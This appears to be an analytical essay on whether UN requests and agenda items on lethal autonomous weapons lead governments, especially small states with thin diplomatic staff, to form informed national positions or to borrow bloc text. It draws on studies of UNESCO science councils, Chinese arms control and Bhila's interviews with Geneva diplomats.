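# Does putting a new technology on a UN agenda give governments informed positions on it?

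## How an agenda item presses governments to take a position

Governments discuss new weapons and technologies in a few standing international forums, most of them inside the United Nations or close to it. A subject enters such a forum when member states vote or agree to put it on the agenda. Every government with a seat then faces questions about it, including governments that do not own the technology, have no law on it and have never assigned an official to it. They respond by voting on a text, answering a letter, speaking in a debate or accepting a paragraph. The response may be a national position, meaning a view that a government has cleared internally and states as its own. Some national positions are informed, meaning they rest on the government's own analysis of the technology, the law and its interests. Others are boilerplate, standard text reused from a bloc, an ally or an earlier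 speech, which commits the speaker to little. Diplomats and scholars disagree about which kind an agenda item tends to produce.

The UN has pressed governments in this way to take a position on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on them, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). The resolution asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns they raise, and on the role of humans in the use of force. It also gave the subject its own agenda item for the following year. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) wrote to every member and observer state on 1 February 2024. The UN Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), reproduced the replies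 received by 25 May.

Suppose the letter reaches a diplomat from a small state who covers all of disarmament in Geneva by herself. She is a composite, but each of the ten diplomats interviewed for *Strained missions* (Bhila, 2024) was the only person at their mission dealing with disarmament. She has 114 days to reply, and a formal session on the same weapons takes up a week of that time in March. In the month the letter arrives, UNODA (2024) also invites her government to report on its action against the illicit trade in small arms.

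### From the letter to the statement

The letter is a note verbale, a formal note in the third person. It quotes the relevant paragraph of the resolution, sets a deadline and explains how to submit. A government that misses the deadline can still have its views published, but fewer people will read them. When UNODA (2025) invited international organisations to give views on military AI, it said it would post late replies on its website but issue no addendum to the report.

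Every decision normally goes through the capital, as Bhila found, so our diplomat cannot answer the letter on her own authority. She forwards it to her foreign ministry with a covering message. If nobody there works on autonomous weapons, her few paragraphs on what they are, who wants what and whether the country should care may be all the analysis the ministry has.

A desk officer in the capital may then draft the position, or the diplomat may draft it herself and send home the text she hopes to receive back as her instructions. Either can easily draw on the resolution, last year's speech, a regional group's declaration or a friendly delegation's paper. Outside bodies also help. After the General Assembly asked for views on military AI, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published a briefing note to support states.

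The text then needs clearance from other ministries. The defence ministry will usually want to see it, and perhaps the justice ministry or whichever office handles technology. It matters which ministry drafts the text. In interviews with officials from all the UN's regional groups, Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, heard that foreign ministries tend to put humanitarian concerns first, while defence ministries prioritise the weapons' military usefulness. This is the impression of people inside the process, not a count, but it fits the two ministries' roles. Clearance can involve a real argument over what the country wants, but where no one in the defence ministry has studied the subject, it can mean only that nobody objected before the deadline.

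The capital then instructs the diplomat on what to submit or say, how to vote, and how far she may compromise if the text changes. She uploads the statement or reads it aloud, and everyone else sees only this last step. Two governments can deliver nearly identical statements, one after months of work between ministries and the other after an afternoon working from a regional declaration, and a reader in New York will have trouble telling which is which.

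### The forums and their decision rules

The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. All 193 UN members sit on it, and it meets every autumn in New York to consider about 70 draft resolutions, by Bhila's figure. A draft needs only a majority to pass, and the full Assembly then makes its own decision on it. The Committee approved the autonomous weapons text on 1 November 2023, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the Assembly adopted it seven weeks later.

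The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so in practice a text passes if no party openly objects. The treaty had 128 parties at its latest review conference in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Bhila counts 63 states of the Global South outside the treaty, but only one Western state, Andorra.

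Both bodies hand detailed work to smaller or longer-running groups. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a UN working group whose members speak for their governments, despite being called experts. The CCW's group on autonomous weapons is open to all states, including those that have not joined the treaty. The groups that dealt with state cyber operations had a small fixed membership, so most governments had no seat and could not be questioned there. Every UN member may join an open-ended working group (OEWG).

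Officials disagree about whether majority voting or consensus gives better results. Some who spoke to Blanchard and Goussac distrusted Assembly resolutions, because a majority vote can create a false impression of worldwide agreement. Others complained that consensus leads to deadlock. The decision rule also determines how much a government has to know before it can take part.

### Votes, letters, drafting and joint statements

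In a recorded vote, a government only has to vote yes, no or abstain. The UN General Assembly adopted its two-page resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and no delegation had to give a reason. Some choose to explain their votes. Egypt's representative, for instance, said after voting in favour that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). But a diplomat with 70 drafts to consider will mostly look at who sponsored a text, how her government voted last time and how friendly governments intend to vote.

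Governments do not always have to give even a one-word answer. The Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote, so no individual positions are recorded. It adopted a yearly resolution on the illicit small arms trade this way from 2022 to 2025. In October 2026 the First Committee voted on the text, with 178 governments in favour and only the United States against, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). Opposition from one government had made the others' tacit position public.

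A request for views is harder to meet, because a government has to write its own answer instead of endorsing one. On autonomous weapons, 152 states voted to request views. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) counts 49 individual states that had replied by August 2024. So roughly two thirds of the governments that voted for the request did not send their own views, though some of them signed joint replies.

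The number of requests is part of the explanation. In 2025, UNODA asked states for their views on promoting multilateralism in disarmament (UNODA 2025), and in a separate letter it asked for views on how to eliminate nuclear weapons. These were two of several requests. The format also sometimes leaves little room for a detailed reply. For one report due that spring, UNODA set a limit of 10,700 words, including all states' submissions. If every member state had replied at equal length, each would have had about 55 words, though longer replies could go on the website. The autonomous weapons report allowed far more space and ran to 179 pages, so governments had room to reply in detail.

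Drafting a text line by line under consensus requires much more of governments. At the March 2026 session of the UN's autonomous weapons group, for example, the chair skipped general statements and took delegations through a draft "box by box", on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was (transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He had also planned two evening sessions that week. In the first box alone, he had replaced "user" with "operator". He had also put "identify" back beside "select" and "engage", because several delegations held that identifying a target and selecting it are distinct phases. To support or resist that change, a delegate needs to know how targeting works and which existing systems the wider wording would cover. The delegate also needs instructions that cover the point, or officials in the capital who can be reached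 for them.

A policy can depend on a single word. At the November 2026 review conference, Russia would not accept that the parties should "negotiate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the word was changed to "elaborate" at about 3:30 a.m., according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from an organisation that campaigns for such rules. A delegate who did not know what difference the verb made could not have told whether her government had lost anything by the change.

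Bhila argues that voting demands little of small states and is more political than technical, since a government can vote on a text to which it contributed nothing, while consensus obliges states to understand the substance of an issue before they make law on it. That is right about the states that speak in the negotiations, but I would not extend it to every state present. Consensus requires only that nobody object, so a delegation that has not read the draft can meet that condition by staying silent. Governments therefore need to understand the issue if they want to change or stop something in the draft, but otherwise they need to know almost nothing about it.

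Of the requests a government receives, an invitation to join a group statement takes the least work to answer. Another government has already written the text, so the answer is yes or no, sometimes with a chance to adjust a phrase. Austria gathered 70 states behind a joint statement on autonomous weapons in 2022, and in September 2025, 42 states jointly declared that the current draft was a sufficient basis for the group discussing it to finish its task. Signing has several benefits for a small delegation. Its name appears on a text with real content, it has company if a large power complains, and it may get more speaking time, since in the March 2026 session a group's speaker had five minutes for general remarks and a single state had three. It is less clear what a signature shows about a government's own thinking, because one signatory may have spent a year shaping the text and another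 may have agreed to it quickly.

### Ways of not answering

A government that would prefer to have no position can avoid taking one in several ways. It can miss the vote, as 26 of the 193 members did on the 2023 resolution, when 167 votes were recorded. Some may have been avoiding the question and others may have been short of staff three days before Christmas, but the tally does not show which. A government can also abstain, which Bhila describes as the choice of states that do not have a position or do not wish to have one, although an abstention can also be a carefully weighed signal to both sides. It can ignore the letter or stay silent during the drafting. Its delegation can also say that it has no instructions. This is often true of small missions, but large powers use this reason too. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation gave it for refusing negotiations of any kind.

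A government can also join a bloc's reply instead of writing its own. The Secretary-General's report contains two joint replies, one from 22 mostly Latin American states and one from a cross-regional group of 14. Seventeen governments appear in the report only as signatories of one or both. Brazil and Chile, two of the 17, had sent their own texts by August, but the other 15 answered only through the joint replies.

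Governments are "forced" to take a position only by political pressure, since no law requires them to. In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly instructed the Secretary-General to ask governments instead of asking them directly. Some resolutions are more direct, such as one on nuclear disarmament, quoted in a letter from UNODA, in which the Assembly "requests all States" to report on the measures they have taken. But a state that ignores this request breaks no obligation. The pressure comes from a forum's votes, requests and drafts, which allow others to read even silence as a stance.

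Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, keeps a public page on each state's position. Bosnia and Herzegovina replied to the Secretary-General, raising concerns about reliability and moral responsibility, but the monitors still listed it as having "not yet declared its position" on a treaty. By November 2026, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. When a government is missing from such a list, others have in a sense given it a position, and its diplomats can expect people to raise it with them.

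There are three main views of how this pressure affects a government. The first is that it makes governments learn, because officials have to work out what they think before they can answer. The second is that governments copy their answers from a bloc or an ally, because this satisfies the request with much less work. The third is that governments settle their interests at home and only state in forums what they have already decided.

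## The view that being asked makes governments learn

The learning view starts from the observation that most governments have no opinion on most subjects and that officials work on whatever has a deadline. A small foreign ministry would waste staff time if it tried to form an opinion on everything. A letter from the UN about autonomous weapons sets a deadline for ministries that might otherwise have left the subject alone for another ten years, and some officials find out what their country has at stake while trying to meet it.

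Defenders of this view can admit that many first replies are thin and that officials copy some of them from elsewhere, because their claim is that ministries learn over several rounds of being asked. A fair test would compare what a small state knows after answering four letters with what it would have known if nobody had written to it, not with what a large state with its own weapons laboratories knows.

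### From a letter to a lasting office

The process begins with a question that an official has to deal with. Our diplomat in Geneva can read a newspaper article about armed drones and forget it, but she has to forward a note verbale or decide not to. Somebody in the capital then has to take responsibility for the file. In a ministry where nobody was responsible for it before, this step probably matters most, because the same official will get the next letter and the next awkward question from the minister, and so has a reason to be better prepared each time.

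The official newly responsible for the issue looks for help, perhaps from an engineer at the national university, a military lawyer or a friendly delegation. Governments can now also use a handbook on writing national positions on cyber operations. Ministries then have to talk to each other to clear the text. If the foreign ministry favours a ban while the defence ministry is pricing the same weapons, they may discover the conflict through a draft reply. Finally, the work leaves something that the next official can start from after the meeting, which may be a new post, a committee or only a folder containing last year's reasoning.

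Any of these steps can fail. The official may move to an embassy abroad after three years, or the defence ministry may approve the text without reading it. The view therefore depends on governments being asked repeatedly, and it should hold better where a subject is on a forum's agenda every year than where it appears only once.

"Learning" can also mean either changing one's mind or becoming better informed, and the two are easily confused. In *The Interaction of International and Domestic Institutions*, Drezner separates persuasion, which changes what a government wants, from bargaining and coercion, which change only the advantages and disadvantages of pursuing it. His example of persuasion is the treaty limiting missile defences in the early 1970s. Soviet officials saw nothing wrong with defensive weapons until American negotiators convinced them that such defences would make a first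 strike more tempting. But a government can learn a great deal without changing its mind. It might study autonomous weapons, decide to buy them and oppose a treaty with better arguments than it had before, and its position would still be an informed one.

### Science councils in countries with few scientists

The best-known evidence that international organisations can lead governments to create new offices comes from science policy. In *International organizations as teachers of norms*, Martha Finnemore (1993) asked why states around the world had set up bureaucracies to plan and coordinate national science. The usual explanation was that a state with many scientists, a large research budget or a serious military rival would eventually need someone to coordinate the work, and domestic groups would press for it.

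If so, states should have created these bodies when their circumstances called for them. Finnemore compared when states adopted them with measures of need, including the number of working researchers, research spending, national income and military spending, and found no correlation. The Congo created its national research council in 1963, when it reported nine scientists in research and development. Cameroon created its own two years later, when it had eighty.

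She traced adoption instead to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO officials began by surveying national research councils, which was close to asking for their views, and published the results in 1953. Regional conferences followed, then visits to individual countries. The STEPS Centre's *UNESCO Regional Centres for Science and Technology* describes how an expert first came on a short mission to assess the situation and identify problems for research. Finnemore lists 15 countries where missions to establish a science policy body were complete or under way. From 1966 UNESCO also published a directory of such bodies, so any government could check whether its neighbours had one.

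Lebanon went through something like the full sequence, and its officials had views of their own and argued for them. In May 1961 a UNESCO official, Yvan de Hemptinne, proposed an elaborate three-tiered science body for the country, which his superiors made him simplify. His version guaranteed the new council at least 1 percent of the state budget. Lebanon's own scientific commission wrote a competing draft law that November. In February 1962 UNESCO commented on the Lebanese text and combined the two drafts. The president's office took part in the negotiations. Foreign consultants were still reporting on the country's science policy in 1967 and 1968.

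In Tanzania the same programme produced very little at first. In 1967 a visiting consultant found that the national research council's draft constitution had been lying in the Ministry of Agriculture for about 14 months. He concluded that few people there wanted the council, or that those who did lacked the influence to get it.

Finnemore's result is strong evidence that an international organisation can cause governments to create offices they would not otherwise have created. It does not show that the offices worked well, because her comparison concerns when states set them up, not how they performed afterwards. A council with nine scientists to coordinate had little work to learn from. Drezner complains that, in her account, domestic institutions copy accepted practice without understanding the logic behind it. If they did, her result supports the rival view, that governments imitate a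 form without acquiring its function, at least as well as it supports this one. Finnemore also acknowledges that she worked mainly from UNESCO's archives in Paris, which may make UNESCO look more important than files in national capitals would.

UNESCO also did much more than ask governments questions. Its staff travelled to member states, drafted laws and came back to check, and they taught that every state should have a body of this type. The UN disarmament office has no equivalent policy to teach on autonomous weapons, because its member states disagree about what the policy should be. It sends them a letter with a deadline. UNIDIR's briefing notes come closer to teaching, but they provide much less help than a consultant who helps to write the law. Finnemore's findings are therefore better evidence that governments learn from sustained help than that they learn from being asked questions.

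### China's arms control specialists

China offers evidence from disarmament itself. It joined the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum for negotiating arms control treaties, in 1980, after years of denouncing much of what such forums produced. In *Social States*, Alastair Iain Johnston followed the attitudes of Chinese diplomats over the next two decades, both there and in the talks on a nuclear test ban, the CCW, and the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asia-Pacific governments. He looked for signs that diplomats were copying others in an unfamiliar setting, going along with the group for the sake of their country's standing, or being persuaded by argument. He concluded that growing social contact in these institutions led Chinese officials to accept more cooperative commitments, including ones that constrained China.

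This was a hard test in one respect. *International Security Institutions*, a survey of research on the subject, notes that theorists have expected institutions to matter least in security affairs. If discussion in Geneva could influence a nuclear power on its own weapons, it might influence other governments on many other subjects.

Johnston's conclusion is about willingness to cooperate, though. The better source on staff and procedures is *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), for which Gill and Medeiros interviewed Chinese officials and specialists. They argue that the need to take part in a growing treaty agenda created a demand for institutions and experts. In 1997 the foreign ministry set up an arms control department with four divisions. Three covered nuclear, chemical and biological, and conventional and missile questions respectively,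 and the fourth mainly did research. The ministry set up the department while it was shrinking as a whole, which suggests that somebody senior thought the work important.

China used its new expertise to decide whether to join the test ban. Officers and weapons scientists argued that China was not technically ready to stop testing, since the United States had run far more tests and could maintain its warheads without further testing. The foreign ministry replied that China's standing was at stake and that a ban would help create peaceful conditions for economic growth. China exploded six devices in 25 months while the talks went on. Its leaders then sided with the foreign ministry, and China signed in 1996. The decision rested on an argument about the technology and the national interest between people who understood both.

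China's defence white papers are a more ambiguous case. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum asked its members for yearly statements of defence policy, and three months later China published its first white paper on arms control. For a broader one in 1998, the army led a team of six or seven experts that included the foreign ministry's new department, and timed publication for the forum's next meeting. One Chinese diplomat told Gill and Medeiros that the impetus came directly from the forum. The multilateral request therefore led ministries to work together, but most of what they wrote had already appeared in earlier official statements. Gill and Medeiros judge that the paper came out of significant deliberation, though a reader could easily have missed this from the text alone.

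The forums were far from the only pressure on China in these years. Japan froze grant aid over the nuclear tests, and after January 1996 China was the only country still testing. In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, Medeiros (2002) credits American diplomacy with a significant share of the changes in Chinese policy on the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, and with helping to foster the specialist community itself. He treats China's bureaucratic capacity as a separate factor, which both helped and limited what the Americans could achieve. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, testimony from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, attributes the same changes to Beijing's own growing recognition of the dangers. These accounts can all be partly true, and because the pressures arrived together, nobody can say with much precision what China would have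 built without the forums.

China also had resources that most governments lack. It had physicists, weapons institutes and military planners before it had an arms control department. Taking part in treaty talks brought some of their knowledge into the foreign ministry and gave it a use in policy. That is easier than building expertise from nothing, which a state with one disarmament official in Geneva and no weapons laboratory would have to do. So although China is a hard test of whether forums can make a government more cooperative, it is an easy test of whether they can make one competent.

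Even in China, offices did not always share expertise, and routines did not always last. Gill and Medeiros recount that in the 1980s the foreign ministry's American department had a draft of new international guidelines on missile exports while another part of the ministry was negotiating a missile sale to Saudi Arabia that contradicted them. China also reported its arms trade to a UN register every year from the register's start, but in 1998 it stopped in protest at an American entry that listed exports to Taiwan, even though it still had its arms control department.

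Much of the rest lasted too. China was still publishing arms control white papers in 2025, and the Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) interprets the latest as a sign that China now wants to design the rules and not merely take part. At the 2022 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, China resisted new commitments on transparency and fought off calls for a moratorium on producing material for bombs. This fits the learning view well enough if learning means coming to know what one wants, but it does not suggest that a better-informed China is a more agreeable one.

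### Whether anyone reads the answer

Human rights treaties come closer to testing the effect of asking than UNESCO or the test ban talks do, because their parties must report on their own conduct every few years. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied whether this repeated reporting improves the reports and the conduct. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), they used data on states' reports under the Convention against Torture and found that reporting helped reduce torture and inhumane treatment. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), they examined several treaties to find out why. One reason was learning and capacity building inside government, much as the steps above would suggest. The others were socialisation of officials, development of law, and pressure from groups at home.

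Governments that report diligently may be the ones already inclined to improve, which is a problem for all research of this kind. Even if the effect is real, it comes from a process with features that a UN request for views on weapons lacks. A committee of independent experts reads each human rights report, questions a delegation about it in person and publishes its conclusions. Local organisations send in their own accounts, which makes it risky for a government to leave things out. When the next report is due, the committee can ask what happened to its last recommendations.

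By contrast, no expert committee graded the 2024 replies on autonomous weapons or called anyone back to explain a vague paragraph, and a government could send the same paragraph the following year. The subject is also harder, because most governments have no autonomous weapons programme that their officials can consult in the way that officials writing about prisons can consult the prison service.

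Line-by-line drafting provides some of the missing scrutiny, since other delegates can ask a government to defend the wording it wants. The setting may matter too. Drezner, drawing on Johnston's work, notes that strong enforcement powers can make an institution worse at persuasion, and that the ASEAN Regional Forum's small size helped it persuade. The learning view is therefore most plausible for governments that speak in a working group year after year, and much less plausible for those that only receive a letter sent to all 193 member states.

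### What the view predicts

If being asked makes governments learn, their positions should become more specific over time. A state might begin by calling for human control over weapons, which almost nobody opposes. A few years later, it should be able to say which decisions a human must make, what information the operator needs, and whether existing air defence systems would meet those requirements. It should sometimes depart from its bloc's text and be able to explain why. It should also revise its position as the technology changes.

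If this view is right, being asked should also leave behind an official or unit responsible for the subject, ministries that consult each other between sessions, and a file that a successor can use. These should survive a year in which the item drops off the agenda. They should also have appeared after the asking began, since a defence ministry that was already running a research programme when the first letter arrived did not learn from being asked. And they should be more common in states that took part repeatedly than in similar states that stayed away.

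## The view that governments answer with borrowed words

In the second view, officials who receive the same letter and deadline borrow their answers. A desk officer who knows nothing about autonomous weapons has perhaps two days to spare for the reply. Commissioning a study would take months, so she copies a text from her regional group or a friendly delegation and makes a few changes.

A government gains something by having a position but very little more by working it out for itself, so even diligent officials may borrow one. Either way, the government's name appears in the UN's report and friendly delegations get the support they wanted. Repeated requests, which the learning view relies on, may only make the ministry quicker at answering. By the fourth letter it has a folder of approved sentences, and the reply takes an afternoon. That folder could be why nobody at the ministry thinks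 about the subject again, even though it might look like institutional memory.

### Why states copy each other

In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), Meyer, Boli and colleagues ask why countries that differ so much in wealth and history have such similar ministries, constitutions and official goals. They imagine explorers finding an unknown society on an island. An outsider who knew nothing of its customs could predict that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a census, an economic policy and a seat at the UN. Its leaders and their foreign advisers would be following a worldwide model of what a proper state has. The science councils that UNESCO taught governments to set up fit this account well.

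The islanders would find it much easier to adopt these forms than to make them work. Meyer and colleagues call the resulting gap between what a state has formally adopted and what it does "decoupling". A government that cannot build schools can still create an education ministry. If it cannot do that, it can write a plan, and if it cannot write a plan, it can include the principle in a general statement of values. A speech calling for human control over weapons requires about as little of a government as anything on this list, particularly if the country has no such weapons.

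One of Meyer and colleagues' examples resembles a UN request for views. In the 1950s UNESCO statisticians wanted comparable figures on school enrolment, so they chose to report them for six years of primary school followed by two three-year secondary stages. In later decades many countries, influenced by this format, organised their schools in the same blocks, generally without investigating whether the arrangement suited them. This changed real schools, so a borrowed policy can have consequences. Women's university enrolment also rose rapidly in rich and poor countries at about the same time, which Meyer and colleagues attribute to shared models too.

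Their theory is less helpful where governments have no single model to copy. According to Bhila, most states have called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the heavily armed powers prefer to interpret existing law. A government that copies others still has to decide which ones to copy, and a theory of worldwide scripts does not explain that choice.

### A courthouse used twice in a year

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) ask why governments and donors have achieved so little in decades of administrative reform. One of their answers is "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one, which hides its inability to do the same job. In Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission built a modern courthouse and a jail, each costing millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a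 backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

After its reforms, Mozambique had a better system for managing public money, by donors' criteria, than any African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But it averaged a B for changing laws and procedures and a C for putting them into practice. Officials in the spending ministries said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

According to Pritchett and colleagues, an organisation can justify itself either by its results or by its resemblance to something that works elsewhere. If the people above it accept resemblance, its staff gain nothing by experimenting and follow the rules. Donors encourage this because they can count training sessions and new policies more easily than they can show that a government works better. Reformers also tend to give new organisations tasks they cannot yet handle, which Pritchett and colleagues call "premature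 load bearing", and the strain prevents them from learning. The UN's 2023 request on autonomous weapons carries a similar risk, because it put the same questions to governments with research programmes on these weapons and to governments with nobody working on them.

Pritchett and colleagues did not study diplomacy. Mimicry is probably easier with a national position than with a court or a school, because people can see when public services fail. In 1996 researchers found 48 percent of teachers absent from the rural Indian schools they surveyed. The government launched a national programme to improve schooling in 2001, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure was again 48 percent. An empty position on autonomous weapons produces no comparable figure, and it can remain in a UN report for years before anyone tries to use it.

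### What ten diplomats said

The best evidence from the weapons talks is Bhila's study. Between May and December 2023, he interviewed ten diplomats in Geneva on condition of anonymity. Four represented African states, three Asian states, two Latin American states and one a Middle Eastern state. He defined small states by military, economic and diplomatic weakness rather than population, so the Asian ones had up to 45 million people. He also observed the CCW's group on autonomous weapons from 2022 and reviewed recordings of its sessions back to 2017, looking at who took part, what they said and how long they spoke.

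He found that most small states in the Global South have no policy on emerging technologies. American, British, Chinese and French diplomats can start from national AI policies or defence directives, but the people he interviewed had to decide based on what was useful at the time. They also had few experts to call on. One said that delegations like theirs did not have "the luxury" of eight specialists in the room, or even of flying in one, since many of their capitals were 12 or 14 hours away. A delegate from an arms-producing country once asked another of the ten which paragraph of the group's report they were in charge of. The delegate had assumed every country divided the report among its experts, but this diplomat was reading all of it alone.

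Other evidence suggests these ten missions are not unusual. Zimbabwe had 12 people in Geneva to follow everything from disarmament to human rights and the environment, according to *non western thought in negotiations on killer robots*, a post by the Pakistani legal research institute RSIL. The post adds that a report under discussion in the CCW was available only in English, although more than half of Africa's states are French-speaking.

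Officials in many capitals have little interest in autonomous weapons. One diplomat told Bhila that nuclear weapons were their country's priority in disarmament, and called the idea of thinking about autonomous ones "far-fetched". In three interviews he heard the phrase "bread and butter" used for priority issues, which for these governments include debt, terrorism and underdevelopment. A diplomat who wants ministry officials to care about autonomous weapons has to become the expert first and then persuade them.

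Diplomats can also get into trouble for raising new ideas. An African diplomat in New York who had raised gender inequality in disarmament debates received a call from the capital, with a strong warning about introducing ideas that had not been discussed at home. Diplomats who receive or hear of such warnings have good reason to repeat language their ministry has already approved.

At one session Bhila asked a small state's delegate for their view of the discussions. The delegate said they had thoughts of their own, but "we are waiting to see what our partners think about the issue". Bhila took this to mean that the government could not develop a position until China and Russia had shown whether they supported a treaty. This was a single remark, and the words he quotes do not name the partners. If he read it correctly, the government had begun to form an opinion but would not state it until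 it knew the downsides of doing so, and a lack of time or knowledge was not the main obstacle.

### How a bloc statement gets written

In 2017 and 2018, the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, issued statements supporting rules on autonomous weapons. One diplomat told Bhila that the country chairing a group writes such statements by reusing what the group has said before, "just changing a few things to match the current situation". If the diplomat was right, a member government's declared position may be a text that neither it nor the chair has thought about much that year.

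Large groups also have trouble saying anything specific, because their members disagree. A diplomat from a Non-Aligned country told Bhila that autonomous weapons were very far from the members' common interest. Bhila concludes that these blocs have become places to pledge political solidarity and lack the expertise needed to draft law. His evidence on how they reuse text is thin. It comes from one interview and his own observation, and he does not compare successive statements line by line. But the diplomat was describing ordinary procedure, and groups other than these two probably work the same way.

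Some governments have a better reason than lack of staff for saying little. Bhila heard in several interviews that small developing states sometimes leave an issue out of the weapons talks in exchange for support elsewhere, particularly on trade and development. That support matters a lot to them because, as Jones and Deere Birkbeck point out in *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, small states depend on trade more than any other group of countries but have the weakest voice in making its rules, with few negotiators and small budgets even for trade talks. A government that makes such an exchange has analysed its interests, even if it has not analysed the weapons, but its bland statement would look the same as one from a ministry that had never studied the issue.

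Bhila chose states that had been active in the talks, and all ten had someone in Geneva to interview. Countries with no mission there probably rely on borrowed text even more, or say nothing. But diplomats who talk to a researcher about their difficulties may make their missions sound more helpless than they are.

### Votes without instructions

The General Assembly's voting records offer a larger sample. The political scientist Diana Panke has studied how small states cope with more UN negotiations than they can follow. In *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, Brazys and Panke (2015) found that states with little money cannot develop principled positions of their own on every subject, so they pick the few that affect them most.

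Brazys and Panke tracked 154 issues that the Assembly voted on in more than one session between 1999 and 2010, and recorded every time a government changed its vote. Governments did so in about a tenth of cases. Vanuatu, Tuvalu, Saint Lucia and São Tomé and Príncipe each averaged more than 30 changes a session, while the United States averaged five, and India and China three each. Diplomats said in interviews that when the capital sends no instructions, some delegates miss the vote and others vote as they please. A successor may then vote differently on the same text without anyone at home having changed their mind.

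A vote cast like this is not a national position, informed or otherwise. It doesn't quite fit the borrowing view either, because a delegate who copied last year's vote would be consistent. Some delegates may be following other people's advice, which can change from year to year. Others may be responding to donors. States that received more aid were more likely to change their votes, and some did so repeatedly on the same resolution. Brazys and Panke think this suggests vote-buying, though they cannot prove it from their data.

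The figures also include some changes that look more like learning. Brazys and Panke treated absence as one of four ways to vote, so a delegation that missed a resolution one year and supported it the next counted as having changed its position. They argue that poor states shift partly because they develop priorities on subjects where they used to abstain or stay away.

### Reports to the Security Council

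In April 2004 the Security Council put more pressure on governments than the General Assembly can. Its resolution 1540 obliged every state to adopt laws and controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It also called on governments to report within six months on what they had done. Most governments eventually reported, but about a third had sent nothing after two years. The Council's committee had 129 first reports by April 2006 and 155 by July 2008. Many were only a few pages long. Some governments mainly declared that they had no such weapons, although the resolution was concerned with smugglers, exporters and financiers.

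The committee's experts then sent questions back to governments, tabulated each country's laws and helped match governments with offers of assistance. Over the years, the tables recorded more legislation. That is more improvement than the borrowing view would predict from a request alone, but it came with years of follow-up and practical help. The tables also mostly show which laws exist. A new export control act does not show that customs officers can recognise the equipment it covers. Pritchett and colleagues found the same gap between Mozambique's marks for procedure and for practice.

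### Small delegations that wrote their own text

Bhila's interviews also contain the best evidence against the view that governments borrow their answers. One diplomat described the State of Palestine's delegation on autonomous weapons, which consisted of one woman. She submitted a thoughtful working paper, argued with the American delegation in meetings and met it informally outside them. The diplomat said the Americans took her seriously because of the level of her arguments. Bhila lists diplomats from the Philippines, Panama, Costa Rica, Sierra Leone, Uruguay and Pakistan, among others, as having a reputation for technical depth. A one-person delegation can therefore know the subject well, but it is less clear how much of that knowledge the government keeps when the diplomat leaves.

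Some of these diplomats formed their own group. Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began presenting joint positions in 2020, after finding that their regional blocs could not do the technical work. Peru, El Salvador and Uruguay joined them, followed by Argentina, Ecuador, Palestine and Sierra Leone, and in 2021 the ten submitted their first working paper. It outlined elements for a set of rules, including human control and how people and machines interact. At the time, much of the debate was about whether existing humanitarian law applied to these weapons. The group argued that human control matters in itself, even where a machine could satisfy the legal tests.

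The group later drafted a complete protocol to the CCW. Bhila credits this draft with pushing the larger powers to write their own proposals as draft articles, and one diplomat described the American articles as "the American way of extending their hand". The United States may have had other reasons for choosing that format, and Bhila openly sympathises with the small states. Even so, nobody could have assembled these documents from old bloc statements.

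By 2024 the group had 15 members, having added Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria. A government that joined then could put its name to arguments that others had worked out over four years. In that respect the group had become another source of text to borrow, though a far better one than a recycled declaration.

Joining it could still be sensible. A country with one disarmament diplomat cannot study every weapon, and it may do more good by becoming expert in one subject and relying on partners for others. One of Bhila's interviewees cited Barbados as strong in climate negotiations and absent from most others. Pritchett and colleagues warn against copying, but they see no point in reinventing a vaccine. A vaccine works much the same everywhere, while a court system has to suit the country, and a position on autonomous weapons could resemble either. A ban on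 machines that attack people without human control might be worth adopting as it stands. It is harder to borrow a position on how the rules should treat a country's own air defences, or drones that it plans to buy from a neighbour.

Even to borrow a position sensibly, a government needs some knowledge of its own. It has to know which partner did the analysis and whether that partner has similar interests, and to notice if that changes. Singapore seems to have taken this kind of care. It first saw little merit in joining the autonomous weapons talks, then attended as an observer, and set about joining the CCW in 2023. Bhila suggests that Singapore's AI industry was a reason, though he infers this from watching the sessions and did not interview a Singaporean diplomat.

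### The traces that borrowing would leave

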